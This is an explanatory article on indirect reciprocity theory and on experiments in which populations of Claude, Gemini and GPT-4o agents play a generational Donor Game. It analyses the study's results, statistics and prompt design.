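# Indirect reciprocity and cooperation across generations of language-model agents

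## Reputation, social norms and cultural evolution

Indirect reciprocity means helping someone because others who learn of it will then be more likely to help the helper. In direct reciprocity, the recipient returns the help. Richard Alexander, the biologist who coined the term indirect reciprocity, argued that human moral systems rest on it. In his account, members of a group continually assess one another, and those with a good reputation receive help even from people they have not helped. *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity* (Nowak and Sigmund, 1998) gave the idea a mathematical form that most later work builds on.

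More recently, researchers have applied the theory to large language models (LLMs), the programs behind assistants such as Claude and Gemini. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) had groups of LLM agents play a game about helping strangers. They let the most successful players pass their strategies to newcomers, and repeated this for ten generations. Groups running on one company's model became far more cooperative than groups running on another's. Both the game and the theory of when reputation can sustain cooperation in it come from evolutionary biology.

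### The Donor Game

Each round of the Donor Game, which many authors call the donation game, randomly pairs a donor with a recipient. The donor can help, which costs the donor c and gives the recipient a larger benefit b, or refuse, which leaves both players' payoffs unchanged.

In an example with b = 5 and c = 1, each player acts once as donor and once as recipient. If everyone helps, each player gives up 1 and receives 5, a net gain of 4. If everyone refuses, each ends with 0. A player who refuses while the rest help ends with 5, more than anyone else, and a player who helps while the rest refuse ends with −1. Refusing leaves a player 1 better off whatever the others do, so players who consider only the present exchange all refuse and miss the gain of 4.

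Nowak and Sigmund deliberately ruled out direct reciprocity by giving the same two players a negligible chance of meeting again, so that only reputation could make helping worthwhile. Wedekind and Milinski set up the same situation for people, in an experiment described in *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions*. Eight groups of ten Swiss students played under pseudonyms, each for six rounds as donor and six as recipient, knowing that no recipient could pay them back directly. Helping cost the donor 2 francs and gave the recipient 4. Before choosing, the donor saw every earlier decision the recipient had made about whether to help. Students were more inclined to help those who had helped others, and Vallinder and Hughes cite this result as a reason to take the theory seriously.

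### Image scoring and its condition

The simplest kind of reputation is a running count. In Nowak and Sigmund's model, every player starts with an image score of zero, gains a point for each act of helping and loses one for each refusal. Each player's strategy is a threshold k, and the player helps only recipients whose score is at least k. Nowak and Sigmund simulated 100 players with randomly chosen thresholds and drew 125 pairs per generation, so each player had 2.5 encounters on average. Players then left offspring in proportion to their earnings. After 166 generations the whole population followed the threshold k = 0, which means helping anyone who has not refused more often than helped.

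That simulation assumed that everyone knows everyone's score. To find out how much players need to know about each other for cooperation to work, Nowak and Sigmund simplified the model enough to solve it analytically. In the simpler model, a player's image is good or bad depending on whether they helped the last time they were the donor, and a donor knows a recipient's image with probability q. Defectors never help. Discriminators help unless they know the recipient's image is bad, so they also help recipients whose image they don't know.

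Consider a donor surrounded by discriminators. Helping costs c and earns a good image. Between one turn as donor and the next, a player is on average a recipient once. The image makes a difference on that occasion only if the other player knows it, because an uninformed discriminator helps anyway. A good image is therefore worth q times b, and helping can pay only if

qb > c, or equivalently q > c/b.

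With b = 5 and c = 1, the chance of knowing a recipient's image has to exceed 0.2. If donors know it half the time, a good image is worth 0.5 × 5 = 2.5, more than the 1 a donor gives up by helping. If they know it one time in ten, a good image is worth only 0.5, so a defector saves more by refusing than it loses in help from others.

Meeting the condition is necessary but not sufficient. A generation also has to last long enough for defectors' reputations to affect how others treat them, and Nowak and Sigmund put the minimum average number of rounds at (bq + c)/(bq − c). This is about 2.3 rounds for q = 0.5 and 9 for q = 0.25, a value barely above the threshold. Defectors also win if too few discriminators are present at the start, because a good image brings little benefit when few players take it into account.

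Population size matters for the same reason. A given number of witnesses is a smaller share of a larger group, so q falls as the group grows. When about ten randomly chosen onlookers saw each act, cooperative strategies made up 90 per cent of the population over the long run in groups of 20, 47 per cent in groups of 50 and 18 per cent in groups of 100.

### How unconditional helpers undermine image scoring

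Image scoring has a weakness that better information does not fix. Suppose discriminators have taken over and no defectors remain, so everyone has a good image and everyone helps. A few unconditional helpers, who help whatever the recipient's image, then join the population. Because there is nobody to refuse, the two strategies lead to the same behavior and earn the same. Selection, in which strategies that earn more are kept and copied more often, therefore favors neither, and the share of unconditional helpers drifts up and down by chance.

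If the share of unconditional helpers drifts up far enough, a new defector meets many donors who help regardless. Nowak and Sigmund calculated that with b = 5, c = 1, q = 0.5 and an average of ten rounds per generation, defectors earn more than anyone else and spread once the share of discriminators falls below about 49 per cent. In long simulations with occasional random mutations, the population cycled endlessly as stern discriminators displaced defectors, lenient players spread among the discriminators, and defectors returned. Cooperation lasted much longer when Nowak and Sigmund left unconditional helpers out.

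Theorists call the unconditional helpers second-order free riders. They do their share of the helping but leave it to others to withhold help from those who never give any. Under image scoring, a discriminator who refuses to help a defector loses reputation just as the defector does. In the example with q = 0.5, refusing saves 1 but gives up an expected 2.5. Mistakes make the problem worse, because a player who meant to help and failed looks like a defector, and so does anyone who then refuses to help that player. According to *A tale of two defectors*, image scoring cannot sustain indirect reciprocity once a model includes errors, but "standing", a kind of reputation that takes more information into account, can.

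A donor with second-order information knows whether the recipient helped or refused someone, and also knows about that person. The donor can therefore tell a refusal to help a defector from a refusal to help a decent player. Under justified punishment, which relies on this distinction, a good player who refuses to help a bad one stays good. Punishment here means only withholding help. Some of the experiments with language models add costly punishment, in which a player gives up some of its own resources to take away some of another's.

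### Four assessment norms and the leading eight

An assessment norm is a rule for judging whether helping or refusing to help gives the actor a good or bad reputation. Kawakatsu, Michel-Mata and colleagues (2024), in *When do stereotypes undermine indirect reciprocity?*, describe the four norms that theorists study most. All four approve of helping a good recipient and disapprove of refusing one, so they differ only in how observers judge behaviour towards a bad recipient. The last column gives the level of cooperation that Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025) computed for each norm in *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*. They simulated a population of 100 in which b is five times c, everyone agrees on everyone else's reputation, and mistakes are rare.

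| Norm | Helps a good recipient | Refuses a good recipient | Helps a bad recipient | Refuses a bad recipient | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | good | bad | good | bad | about 0.51 |
| Simple standing | good | bad | good | good | about 0.75 |
| Stern judging | good | bad | bad | good | about 0.96 |
| Shunning | good | bad | bad | bad | about 0.24 |

*Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* (Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase, 2025) proves a result that explains much of this ranking. A norm resists every rare alternative way of behaving exactly when, in each kind of encounter, the act it prescribes gives the donor the higher long-run payoff. Helping gives the higher payoff if the increase in the donor's chance of a good reputation, multiplied by the long-run value of that reputation, exceeds c. For the norms in the table, that value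 is b when all reputations are public and the population helps the good and refuses the bad.

Suppose helping has a benefit of b = 5 and a cost of c = 1, no one makes errors, and a donor meets a recipient with a bad reputation. Under image scoring, the donor earns a good reputation by helping and a bad one by refusing. The good reputation is worth 5 and helping takes only 1, so the donor does better to help even though the strategy prescribes refusal. The population therefore can't stop unconditional helpers from spreading. Under simple standing, the donor keeps a good reputation either way, so helping loses 1 and gains nothing. Discriminators then earn more than unconditional helpers as long as there is an occasional bad player to refuse. Stern judging penalizes unconditional helpers more, because a donor who helps a bad recipient loses its good reputation as well as the 1.

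Shunning is also a stable norm, but it produces little cooperation. A donor who meets a recipient with a bad reputation gets one too, whether or not the donor helps, so bad reputations spread from one encounter to the next.

Stern judging was named by its first proponents, who describe it in *Stern-Judging* as combining prompt forgiveness with implacable punishment. Every encounter has one good move and one bad one, and a single good move restores a lost reputation. However, its high score in the table depends on observers agreeing about reputations. If two observers hold different opinions of a recipient, a refusal to help looks justified to one and selfish to the other, who marks the donor down, and the disagreement grows. When Pires and colleagues let each player keep private opinions, cooperation fell to almost nothing under a norm close to stern judging but stayed moderate under one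 close to image scoring. No norm is best in all circumstances, and a population with poor shared information may be better off with a crude one.

Norms can also take the donor's own previous reputation into account. *The leading eight* (Ohtsuki and Iwasa, 2006) draws on an exhaustive search through every rule that assigns a good or bad reputation based on the donor's act, the donor's reputation and the recipient's reputation. Only eight of these rules could keep cooperation high and stable despite errors. Ohtsuki and Iwasa describe all eight as nice, retaliatory, apologetic and forgiving. Under these rules, good players help each other and stay good by doing so, anyone who refuses to help a good player becomes bad, a good player may refuse to help a bad one without losing its good reputation, and a bad player can become good again by helping a good one.

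These requirements don't settle how to judge a good donor who helps a bad recipient, a bad donor who helps a bad recipient, or a bad donor who refuses to help one. Each can be judged good or bad, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 norms, including simple standing and stern judging. Image scoring and shunning are excluded because under both, a good player who refuses to help a bad one becomes bad. In *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026) derived a stricter version of the same principle for games with several co-players, in which a good player helps when all the others are good and refuses when any of them is bad.

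It is less certain that people approve of refusing to help a bad recipient, as the theory requires. Yamamoto, Suzuki and Umetani (2020), in *Justified defection is neither justified nor unjustified in indirect reciprocity*, gave participants scenarios from daily life and found that they rated such refusals as neither good nor bad, and preferred to withhold judgement. A language model trained on human writing might have learned this hesitation along with human norms.

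### Cultural evolution when a strategy is a piece of text

The strategies discussed so far pass from parent to offspring, like genes. Among people, norms of reciprocity also spread by teaching and imitation. Evolution by selection requires variation, transmission and selection, and Vallinder and Hughes apply these three conditions to this cultural spread. Explaining what the conditions mean in a population of language models requires a few terms.

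A language model is a program trained on a large amount of text to continue any text it receives, which is called the prompt. It calculates how probable each possible next word is and chooses among them. For a player in the Donor Game, the prompt includes the rules, the player's strategy and some record of the recipient's conduct. Sampling temperature controls how often the model chooses a less probable word, so the same prompt produces much the same answer each time at a low temperature and more varied answers at a higher one. Fine-tuning is further training on selected examples or ratings, which developers use to change how the model behaves in all its later uses. In these experiments, an agent is a model together with a name, a strategy and a place in the game.

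Variation means that members of the population differ in their ideas or behaviour. Twelve agents running on the same model can still differ, because random sampling leads the model to write a different strategy for each. Transmission means that ideas pass from one member to another. Here, newcomers receive the strategies of successful agents in their prompts before writing their own. Selection means that some ideas spread more than others. In the experiment, the agents with the most resources at the end of a generation stay and the rest drop out. The model's parameters do not change, so anything the population learns must be in the written strategies.

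In Nowak and Sigmund's simulations, an offspring copied its parent's strategy exactly, except that one time in a thousand it received a random threshold instead. A language model rewrites every written strategy it inherits, and its changes may not be random. If each newcomer proposes to give a little more than the strategies it has just read, generosity will rise from generation to generation even if generous agents earn no more than stingy ones. This tendency to shift inherited strategies in one direction, regardless of what they earned, is a rewriting bias, the counterpart of mutation bias in biology. Selection and rewriting bias can produce the same rise in donations.

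Simple learning programs start with no idea of reputation, and they do badly. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (Lin, Poupart and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2021 experiment in which programs learned the Donor Game by trial and error, with access to public reputation labels. They learned to cooperate only when the experimenters planted agents with fixed strategies among them or added a bonus to their rewards. A language model, by contrast, has been trained on much human writing about fairness, gratitude and free riding, and fine-tuning has usually pushed it towards being helpful. It may therefore be generous to strangers in the first round of the first generation, before the game could have taught it to be.

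Cooperation in populations of language-model agents could come from a prior disposition, which a model shows before any experience in the experiment, or from a learned norm, a rule that agents hold because of what happened or was passed on in their population. The two can mix, since a model may need a disposition towards reciprocity to write down a norm of reciprocity or to follow one it inherits. But they make different predictions. If cooperation is a learned norm, the same model should behave differently with a different history, and newcomers cut off from the inherited strategies should lose the norm. If it is a prior disposition, it should appear in the first generation, persist when the history changes, and disappear when a different model plays the game.

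## How the generational Donor Game works

Vallinder and Hughes ran their experiment on three models: Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-4o. All agents in a population run on the same model. Donors in this version decide how much to give, not just whether to help. At the end of each generation, the six highest-scoring agents stay and six newcomers replace the others.

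| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Agents per generation | 12 |
| Starting resources | 10 units each |
| Rounds per game | 12, which the agents don't know |
| Roles | donor and recipient in alternate rounds |
| Value of a donation | the recipient gets twice what the donor gives up |
| What a donor sees | up to three past donations |
| Games per generation | 2, with scores averaged |
| Generations per run | 10 |
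| Runs per model | 5 |
| Sampling temperature | 0.8 |

In every round the agents form six pairs, so everyone plays. A recipient can pass on its gains when it next acts as donor, and resources build up over the game. The size of a donation varies, but the benefit b is always twice the cost c. At this ratio, Nowak and Sigmund's simpler model would require donors to know a recipient's image more than half the time and a game to last at least three rounds. Both conditions hold here, because from the second round on a donor always sees the recipient's latest donation. In theory, then, reputation could sustain giving, provided that enough agents act on it.

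Keeping the number of rounds secret matters too. Players who know which round is last have no selfish reason to give in it, so they have none in the round before either, and so on back to the start. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proves that universal refusal is the only equilibrium in such a game for self-interested players. It describes Vallinder and Hughes's experiment as one in which cooperation is not an equilibrium, but the proof assumes that players know the length of the game. The paper also shows that in a game without an end, cooperation can be an equilibrium if players value the next round at least c/b (here, half) as much as the present one. An agent that sees at least an even chance of another round could therefore have a selfish reason to give.

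Vallinder and Hughes also state that no agent ever meets a former partner, which would exclude direct reciprocity. This can't be literally true given their other settings. Because roles alternate, the six agents who donate in the first round can only meet the other six, so they must meet some of them again over 12 rounds. In the nearest workable schedule, each agent gives once to each possible recipient, so every pair meets twice, with the roles reversed the second time. The repeat meetings probably make little difference, since agents keep no memory of who gave them what. A donor would learn that its recipient had once given to it only if that gift happened to appear among the past donations it sees.

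### The three prompts

Everything an agent knows about the game comes from three prompts. The system prompt, which stays in place throughout, contains the rules, the goal to "maximize the number of units you have after the final round", and a statement that the best-performing half of the agents will survive to the next generation. It includes nothing about fairness, reputation or cooperation.

Each new agent receives the strategy prompt once, before it plays. In the first generation, the agent invents a strategy from the description of the game. In later generations, it reads the six survivors' strategies as advice, along with their final scores and the instruction "Modify this advice to create your own strategy." The prompt also describes the information donors will receive and includes a reminder that there will be none in the first round. The agent reasons step by step and then states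 its strategy in a single sentence, which is all that later newcomers can inherit from it. Survivors keep the sentence they already have.

An agent receives the donation prompt each time it is the donor. The prompt contains the agent's name and strategy, the generation and round, the recipient's name, and both players' resources. It also contains the trace, a short record of past donations by the recipient and its earlier partners. The agent reasons briefly, then answers with the number of units to donate.

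### From inherited advice to a donation

Vallinder and Hughes print an example of a donation prompt, from round 4 of a third generation. The donor, called 2_4, holds 74 units, and the recipient, 1_3, holds 56. The first part of each name seems to mark the generation in which the agent joined, which would make both of them survivors. The trace has three steps:

- In round 3, 1_3 gave 60 per cent of its resources to 1_2.
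- In round 2, 1_2 gave 50 per cent to 1_10.
- In round 1, 1_10 gave 50 per cent to 1_11.

The donor's strategy in the printed example has no numbers, so suppose instead that 2_4 first read a strategy written by a Claude agent in a first generation. That agent would give 40 per cent in the first round and afterwards the average of the donations in the trace, within limits of 10 and 70 per cent. Suppose also that 2_4 kept this formula but added ten percentage points, as another Claude agent's strategy does. The average of 60, 50 and 50 is 53.3 per cent, so 2_4 gives 63.3 per cent of its 74 units, or about 47. The recipient gets 94 and now has 150, while 2_4 keeps 27. Had 2_4 followed the inherited advice unchanged, it would have given about 39.

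Agent 2_4 receives in round 5. The new donor sees what 2_4 gave to 1_3, what 1_3 gave to 1_2, and what 1_2 gave to 1_10. The donation from round 1 is no longer shown.

A one-step trace would be enough for a crude form of image scoring. The second step adds second-order information. If 1_3 had given only 5 per cent, 2_4 could check whether 1_2 had been stingy before that, which might make the small donation count as justified punishment. A donor sees much of what the recipient saw when it made its own decision, because the later steps of the donor's trace were the first steps of the recipient's trace. Vallinder and Hughes chose the trace because it was the least information that would allow a norm of justified punishment. In informal trials, the models couldn't use a complete history.

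Nobody labels the donations good or bad, so each agent must apply its own assessment norm. The record includes only the recipient's latest donation, so an agent that has refused several times can hide this with one generous gift.

### Small differences in generosity, large differences in score

Vallinder and Hughes measure cooperation by average final resources, the mean number of units that agents hold after the last round. They give the maximum as 30,720 units, which a population reaches if every donor always gives everything. The other values below are calculated from the rules, not taken from experiments.

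Suppose every agent always gives the same fraction d of what it holds. A donor with D units keeps (1 − d)D and enters the next round as a recipient. A recipient with R units enters the next round as a donor with R + 2dD. If everyone gives half, the first round leaves the donors with 5 units and the recipients with 20. In the second round, the agents with 20 units give away 10 each, and those with 5 end up with 25.

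Over many rounds, the holdings of donors and recipients settle into growth by a common factor g per round. Then gD = R + 2dD and gR = (1 − d)D. Eliminating D and R leaves g² − 2dg − (1 − d) = 0, whose positive solution is

g = d + √(d² − d + 1).

| Share that everyone gives | Long-run growth per round | Mean resources after 12 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 10 |
| 20% | 1.12 | 37 |
| 50% | 1.37 | 394 |
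| 60% | 1.47 | 931 |
| 80% | 1.72 | 5,413 |
| 100% | 2.00 | 30,720 |

Growth compounds, so modest differences in generosity produce very large differences in score. Raising donations from 50 to 60 per cent increases the growth factor by about 8 per cent but more than doubles the final score. A population that gives 80 per cent scores almost 14 times as much as one that gives 50 per cent, although it is only 1.6 times as generous. Donation percentages are therefore a better guide than scores to how differently two models' populations behave, because a tenfold or hundredfold gap in score may reflect a much smaller gap in behaviour.

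Each generation plays the game twice because an agent's final score depends on whether it donates or receives in the last round. If all 12 agents give half in every round, those who receive in the last round finish with 577 units and those who donate in it finish with 211. Selection based on a single game would therefore pick the last recipients, even though everyone behaved identically. Vallinder and Hughes have each generation play a second game, with resources and traces reset, so that every agent receives in the final round of one game. They then select on the average of the two scores, which in this example is 394 for everybody.

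### Choices that affect the interpretation

Survival depends on an agent's rank within its population, but Vallinder and Hughes compare models by absolute score, so a strategy can help an agent survive while lowering the population's score. Suppose 11 agents always give half, whatever the recipient has done, and a twelfth never gives. With random pairings, by the calculation above, the refuser averages about 490 units over the two games and the others about 215. If the refuser had also given half, all 12 would have averaged 394. Refusing makes it richer and ensures that it survives, but lowers the population's mean to about 240. Selection can therefore push scores down unless donors use the trace to give less to those who refuse.

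The system prompt gives agents a selfish goal and doesn't tell them to be kind, so if they give a lot, the reason could be either a disposition to give or a belief that giving will benefit them. In a podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Claude Cooperates! Exploring Cultural Evolution in LLM Societies*, Hughes defended the wording by saying that people will prompt agents in much this way, for example to make as much money as possible. But the prompt contains two slightly different aims. An agent that wants as many units as possible has no reason to mind if others get rich, whereas one that wants to survive has to stay ahead of half of them. The prompt also resembles a textbook description of a well-known game, and Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge that some models' training data may have included more such games than others'.

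Newcomers see the survivors' scores along with their advice, so they can favour the advice that earned the most, which amounts to a second round of selection inside the prompt. They can also look for weaknesses to exploit. Nathan Labenz, the interviewer, pointed out that a newcomer who reads that everyone always gives everything can work out that it would win by giving nothing. However, newcomers never see the strategies that failed, and a survivor's score depends partly on the partners it happened to meet.

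With these settings, a run contains 1,440 donations, but they are far from independent because newcomers build on a common stock of strategies. For this reason, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) treat the whole run as the unit of analysis in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*. By that count, Vallinder and Hughes have five observations per model. They also did not run a comparison with randomly chosen survivors, which Pilgrim and colleagues included in their experiment to separate selection from rewriting bias.

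Using one model per population makes it easy to compare models, but it doesn't show how each would fare among agents running other models. Vallinder described one unpublished trial of a mixed population in the interview. The first generation had four agents from each of the three models, and every later generation added two newcomers from each. The scores were only slightly higher than those of GPT-4o alone and declined a little over time. Vallinder attributed this to the GPT-4o agents at first taking advantage of the more generous ones, which then adjusted their strategies.

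Vallinder and Hughes have published their code, and a run cost them between 9 cents and about 10 dollars, depending on the model. But exact replication is getting harder. Anthropic retired Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 28 October 2025, according to its *Model deprecations* page, and OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-4o for outside developers on 14 January 2027. Anthropic also no longer lets developers change the temperature on newer Claude models, so these can't be set to 0.8. Anyone repeating the experiment with them has to rely on default sampling or differences in the prompts for variation among strategies.

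### The comparison with model releases

Vallinder and Hughes present their generations as an idealized model of what happens when OpenAI, Google or Anthropic releases a new version of GPT, Gemini or Claude. New agents join older ones, learn from the more successful of them, and may strengthen or weaken existing habits of cooperation. Testing one model in one conversation would not reveal such gradual changes.

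The comparison with real model releases is loose. Vallinder and Hughes note that real releases have no strict boundaries between generations and that real populations would mix models. Anthropic currently lists 16 Claude models as active. It retires old models to free capacity for new ones, which has little to do with how models rank in their dealings with one another.

Transmission differs even more. A newcomer in the experiment runs on the same model as the agents it learns from and inherits six sentences of advice, whereas a new model release has different parameters and is trained on what its developer chose. The experiment is closer to many people using the same model and copying instructions for their agents from whoever seems to be doing well.

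## What ten generations produced in Claude, Gemini and GPT populations

Only the Claude populations became much more generous. Averaged over five runs, final resources rose across the ten generations for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, changed little for Gemini 1.5 Flash and fell slightly for GPT-4o. Vallinder and Hughes rank the models in that order, but all three date from 2024, so the ranking doesn't cover what Anthropic, Google and OpenAI offer now.

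| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Flash | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score across generations | rises | changes little | falls slightly |
| The five separate runs | three succeed, two fail | several rise, then collapse | all five fall |
| Average change in donations per generation, best run | +4.35% | +1.23% | −1.65% |

The last row covers only each model's highest-scoring run, and Vallinder and Hughes don't state whether its figures are percentage points. If the figures are percentage points, Claude's best population gave away about 39 points more of its resources in the tenth generation than in the first, and GPT-4o's gave away about 15 points less. If each figure is a percentage of the previous generation's level, Claude's donations grew by nearly half over the ten generations and GPT-4o's shrank by about a seventh.

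Because scores compound, one very generous run can raise the average of five, so the separate runs are more informative than the averages. GPT-4o was the most consistent of the three models. Its scores declined in all five runs, which would happen one time in 32 if each run were equally likely to go up or down.

In several Gemini runs, scores rose for some generations and then fell in what Vallinder and Hughes call a "cooperation crash". They don't trace its cause. The pattern resembles the cycles in Nowak and Sigmund's simulations, where lenient players spread and defectors then took advantage of them. But a crash in scores doesn't necessarily mean that cooperation broke down, since a drop in everyone's donations from 60 to 40 per cent would cut the mean final score by about four-fifths.

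Claude populations became cooperative in three of five runs, which gives an exact 95 per cent confidence interval of about 15 to 95 per cent for the true success rate. Vallinder and Hughes write that Claude "reliably generates cooperative communities", but also that its success "is not guaranteed", and the second description fits the data better.

Claude populations run with the same model, prompts and settings ended up with very different levels of cooperation, so the model alone did not determine the outcome. The choice of model still mattered a great deal, since cooperation did not rise in any GPT-4o population.

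### First- and tenth-generation strategies

Vallinder and Hughes print strategies from the first and tenth generations of each model. The table summarizes the main set, which comes from randomly selected agents.

| Model | Generation 1 | Generation 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Open with 40%, then give the average of the donations in the trace, within limits of 10% and 70% | Open with 62%, then give a weighted average of the trace plus 19%, within limits of 28% and 89%; give less to anyone who gave under 24% |
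| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Open with a "moderate" amount, then adjust to what the recipient and its partner gave | The same, with less weight on the partner, a "dynamic forgiveness factor" and penalties for unfairness |
| GPT-4o | Open with 20%, then add 10% if the recipient gave over 50% and subtract 10% if it gave less; never go below 10% | Open with 6%, then add 7% if anyone in the trace gave over 50% and subtract 4% if anyone gave under 25%; stay between 6% and 42% |

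The other published examples follow the same pattern. Two more first-generation Claude strategies open with 40 per cent, and two from the tenth generation open with 55 and 60 per cent. GPT-4o's openings fall from 20 per cent to 1 per cent in one pair and from "a small percentage" to 6 per cent in another.

The rules imply how these strategies would affect a whole population, assuming "plus 19%" and similar phrases mean percentage points. If all 12 agents followed the first-generation Claude strategy, everyone would give 40 per cent in every round, because the average would stay at 40, and each would finish with about 172 units. Under the tenth-generation strategy, donations would start at 62 per cent and reach the 89 per cent ceiling within three or four rounds, since each donor adds 19 points to the rate it sees. The mean score would be between 8,000 and 10,000 units.

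For GPT-4o the same exercise gives much smaller numbers. Agents following its first-generation strategy would open by giving 20 per cent, see that nobody had given more than 50 per cent, and drop to the strategy's minimum of 10 per cent. Agents following the tenth-generation strategy would open at its minimum of 6 per cent and stay there. The final scores are about 20 units for the first strategy and 14 for the second. GPT-4o's decline was small in absolute terms because its agents gave little from the start.

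The two Claude strategies also differ in how they treat an agent that gives nothing. If all agents follow the first-generation rule, a donor holding D units saves 0.4D by refusing to give. In the next round, its own donor sees donations of 0, 40 and 40 per cent, and gives 26.7 per cent instead of 40. That donor holds about 1.27D, since holdings grow by a factor of 1.27 per round when everyone gives 40 per cent, and the recipient gets double what the donor gives up. The refuser therefore loses 2 × 0.133 × 1.27D, or about 0.34D, which is slightly less than it saved.

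Among agents who follow the tenth-generation rule and have reached its ceiling, an agent that refuses to give saves 0.89D, but the next donor then gives it 25 per cent instead of 89. With growth of 1.84 per round, the refuser loses 2 × 0.64 × 1.84D, or about 2.4D, which is far more than it saved. Theory requires that a good reputation bring in more than an agent gives up to earn it. The tenth-generation rule meets this requirement and the first-generation rule doesn't, which is roughly what one would expect if the population had learned a norm of indirect reciprocity.

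The rule is loose, however. With the bonus of 19 points, an agent who gives 64 per cent among others who give 89 still receives 89, so the rule does not support donations above 64 per cent. An actual population also contained different strategies, which its agents applied after a few lines of reasoning, without a calculator.

Claude wrote an escalating rule in the first generation. Under one of the published strategies from that generation, the donor gives the average of the trace plus 10 per cent, up to everything it has. If all 12 agents had followed that rule, donations would have risen from 40 per cent in the first round to 99 per cent in the last, for a mean score of about 2,500 units. Some of the generosity in later Claude generations was therefore available before any agent had inherited anything.

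Vallinder and Hughes point out that strategies became more complex in all three models, most of all in Claude. Much of the added detail has no effect. The tenth-generation Claude strategy in the table raises donations in "the final 14% of rounds", which the agents can't identify because they don't know how long the game is. Another Claude strategy changes after round 15, but the game lasts only 12 rounds. A third adjusts the donation if the recipient's last gift differs by more than ten points from a weighted average, but that gift has a 90 per cent weight in the average, so the difference can never exceed ten. Selection can't have favoured clauses that never affect a donation, and they accumulated because newcomers kept adding to the advice they received.

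Gemini's strategies have the opposite problem. Almost none contain numbers, so a new agent that inherits the advice to give a "moderate" amount has to choose the amount itself. When a population's donations drift up to a generous level, its strategies don't record that level. This may be one reason Gemini's gains didn't last, although nobody has tested it.

### Did a generous start decide the outcome?

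First-generation donations averaged 44 and 47 per cent in the two Claude runs that failed, and 50, 53 and 54 per cent in the three that succeeded. Vallinder and Hughes suggest there is a threshold of initial cooperation below which a society of language-model agents "is doomed to mutual defection".

Five runs are too few to support this. If starting generosity had no influence, the two failures would still fall on the two lowest starters one time in ten, because there are ten ways to pick two runs from five. No other result with two failures in five runs could have made a stronger case. Even if low starts do lead to failure, a gradual effect would explain these figures as well as a threshold between 47 and 50 per cent. Vallinder and Hughes plot the scores of ten further Claude runs with the same settings but don't report their first-generation donations, so those runs don't help answer the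 question.

These averages also reflect more than a starting point, because they cover a whole generation of play, including how the agents responded to each other. A population that followed the first-generation rule of averaging the trace would open with 40 per cent and average 40 over the 12 rounds. One that followed the rule of averaging the trace and adding 10 would also open with 40 per cent but average 71. The runs with higher first-generation averages may have had better rules for responding to others rather than more generous agents at the outset.

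The comparison with Gemini also counts against a single threshold. In each model's best run, Claude's initial donations were not much higher than Gemini's, yet the Claude population improved far more. Any threshold must therefore differ between models, or something else about the model must also matter.

A better experiment would start several populations with the first generation from a successful run and several others with the first generation from a failed run, then count how many in each group succeed. If the inherited strategies decided the result, cooperation would depend on the population's history, which would make it look like a learned norm. Vallinder and Hughes report no such test.

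### Costly punishment

In a second version of the game, a donor could also spend x units to take 2x away from the recipient. Experiments have shown that this kind of punishment can support cooperation among people, and Vallinder and Hughes tested whether it would do the same among language models. They added two sentences to the prompt, one describing the option and one warning the agent that others might punish it too.

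Gemini's agents punished in 14.29 per cent of encounters, and their scores fell steeply. Punishment destroys three units for every unit the donor spends, and units lost early can't grow in later rounds. GPT-4o's agents punished in 1.65 per cent of encounters. Their scores rose a little but stayed low, with no sign of cooperation emerging.

Claude's scores went up, and more of its runs showed substantial improvement than in the original game. But its agents punished in only 0.06 per cent of encounters. Five runs of ten generations contain 7,200 encounters, so if the rate covers all of them, Claude's agents punished someone about four times. So few punishments can't have done much to discipline free riders directly. The abstract's statement that Claude "can make use of" costly punishment is hard to reconcile with how rarely its agents punished.

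One possible explanation is deterrence. An agent that reads "Bear in mind that others may punish you too" may give more to avoid punishment, so the threat would work without being carried out, as it sometimes does among people. Or the threat may not have mattered, and the two sentences may have changed the agents' strategies by making Claude reason about the game differently, for instance as a problem about fairness.

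Chance could also explain the improvement with punishment. Say all five Claude runs with punishment succeeded, compared with three of the five without it. Even if punishment made no difference, there would be a two-in-nine chance that both failures fell among the runs without it. In a figure caption, Vallinder and Hughes describe the effect as a substantial increase, but in the main text they write that punishment "appears to somewhat increase" resources.

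Two controls could fairly easily separate deterrence from the effect of wording. One group of populations could receive the option to punish without the warning, and another could read about punishment in a game where nobody can punish. Without such controls, the result shows only that Claude populations did no worse, and possibly better, when the prompt mentioned punishment.

### The value of a donation and the length of the trace

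Vallinder and Hughes also varied how much a recipient gets for each unit the donor gives up. With multipliers of 1.5 and 3 instead of 2, the broad results stayed the same. Claude populations grew more cooperative, Gemini populations changed little and GPT-4o populations became less cooperative.

Theory gives no reason to expect a reversal. In Nowak and Sigmund's simpler model, where donors always know a recipient's image, reputation can sustain helping if a game lasts more than five rounds at a multiplier of 1.5, or more than two at a multiplier of 3. A 12-round game meets both conditions. GPT-4o's agents kept becoming stingier even when every unit they gave was tripled, which is more surprising. Agents that weighed costs against benefits might have changed direction at some point, so the result is consistent with GPT-4o being cautious from the start, at least within this range of stakes.

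The length of the trace made more difference. When it was limited to one step, so that donors saw only the recipient's own last donation, Claude's rise was weaker and Gemini's modest gains disappeared. Gemini's runs varied a lot with the full trace, so the loss of its gains is weak evidence by itself. Vallinder and Hughes conclude that success depends partly on second-order information. They suggest that the longer trace may allow more complex norms, such as justified punishment, or may just tell donors more about how generous the population is.

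The published Claude strategies support the second explanation. A donor who punished justifiably would excuse a recipient for giving little to a stingy partner, but the tenth-generation Claude strategy in the table penalises the recipient for the partner's stinginess as well. It puts a weight of 76 per cent on the recipient's last donation, 19 per cent on the partner's and 5 per cent on the donation before that.

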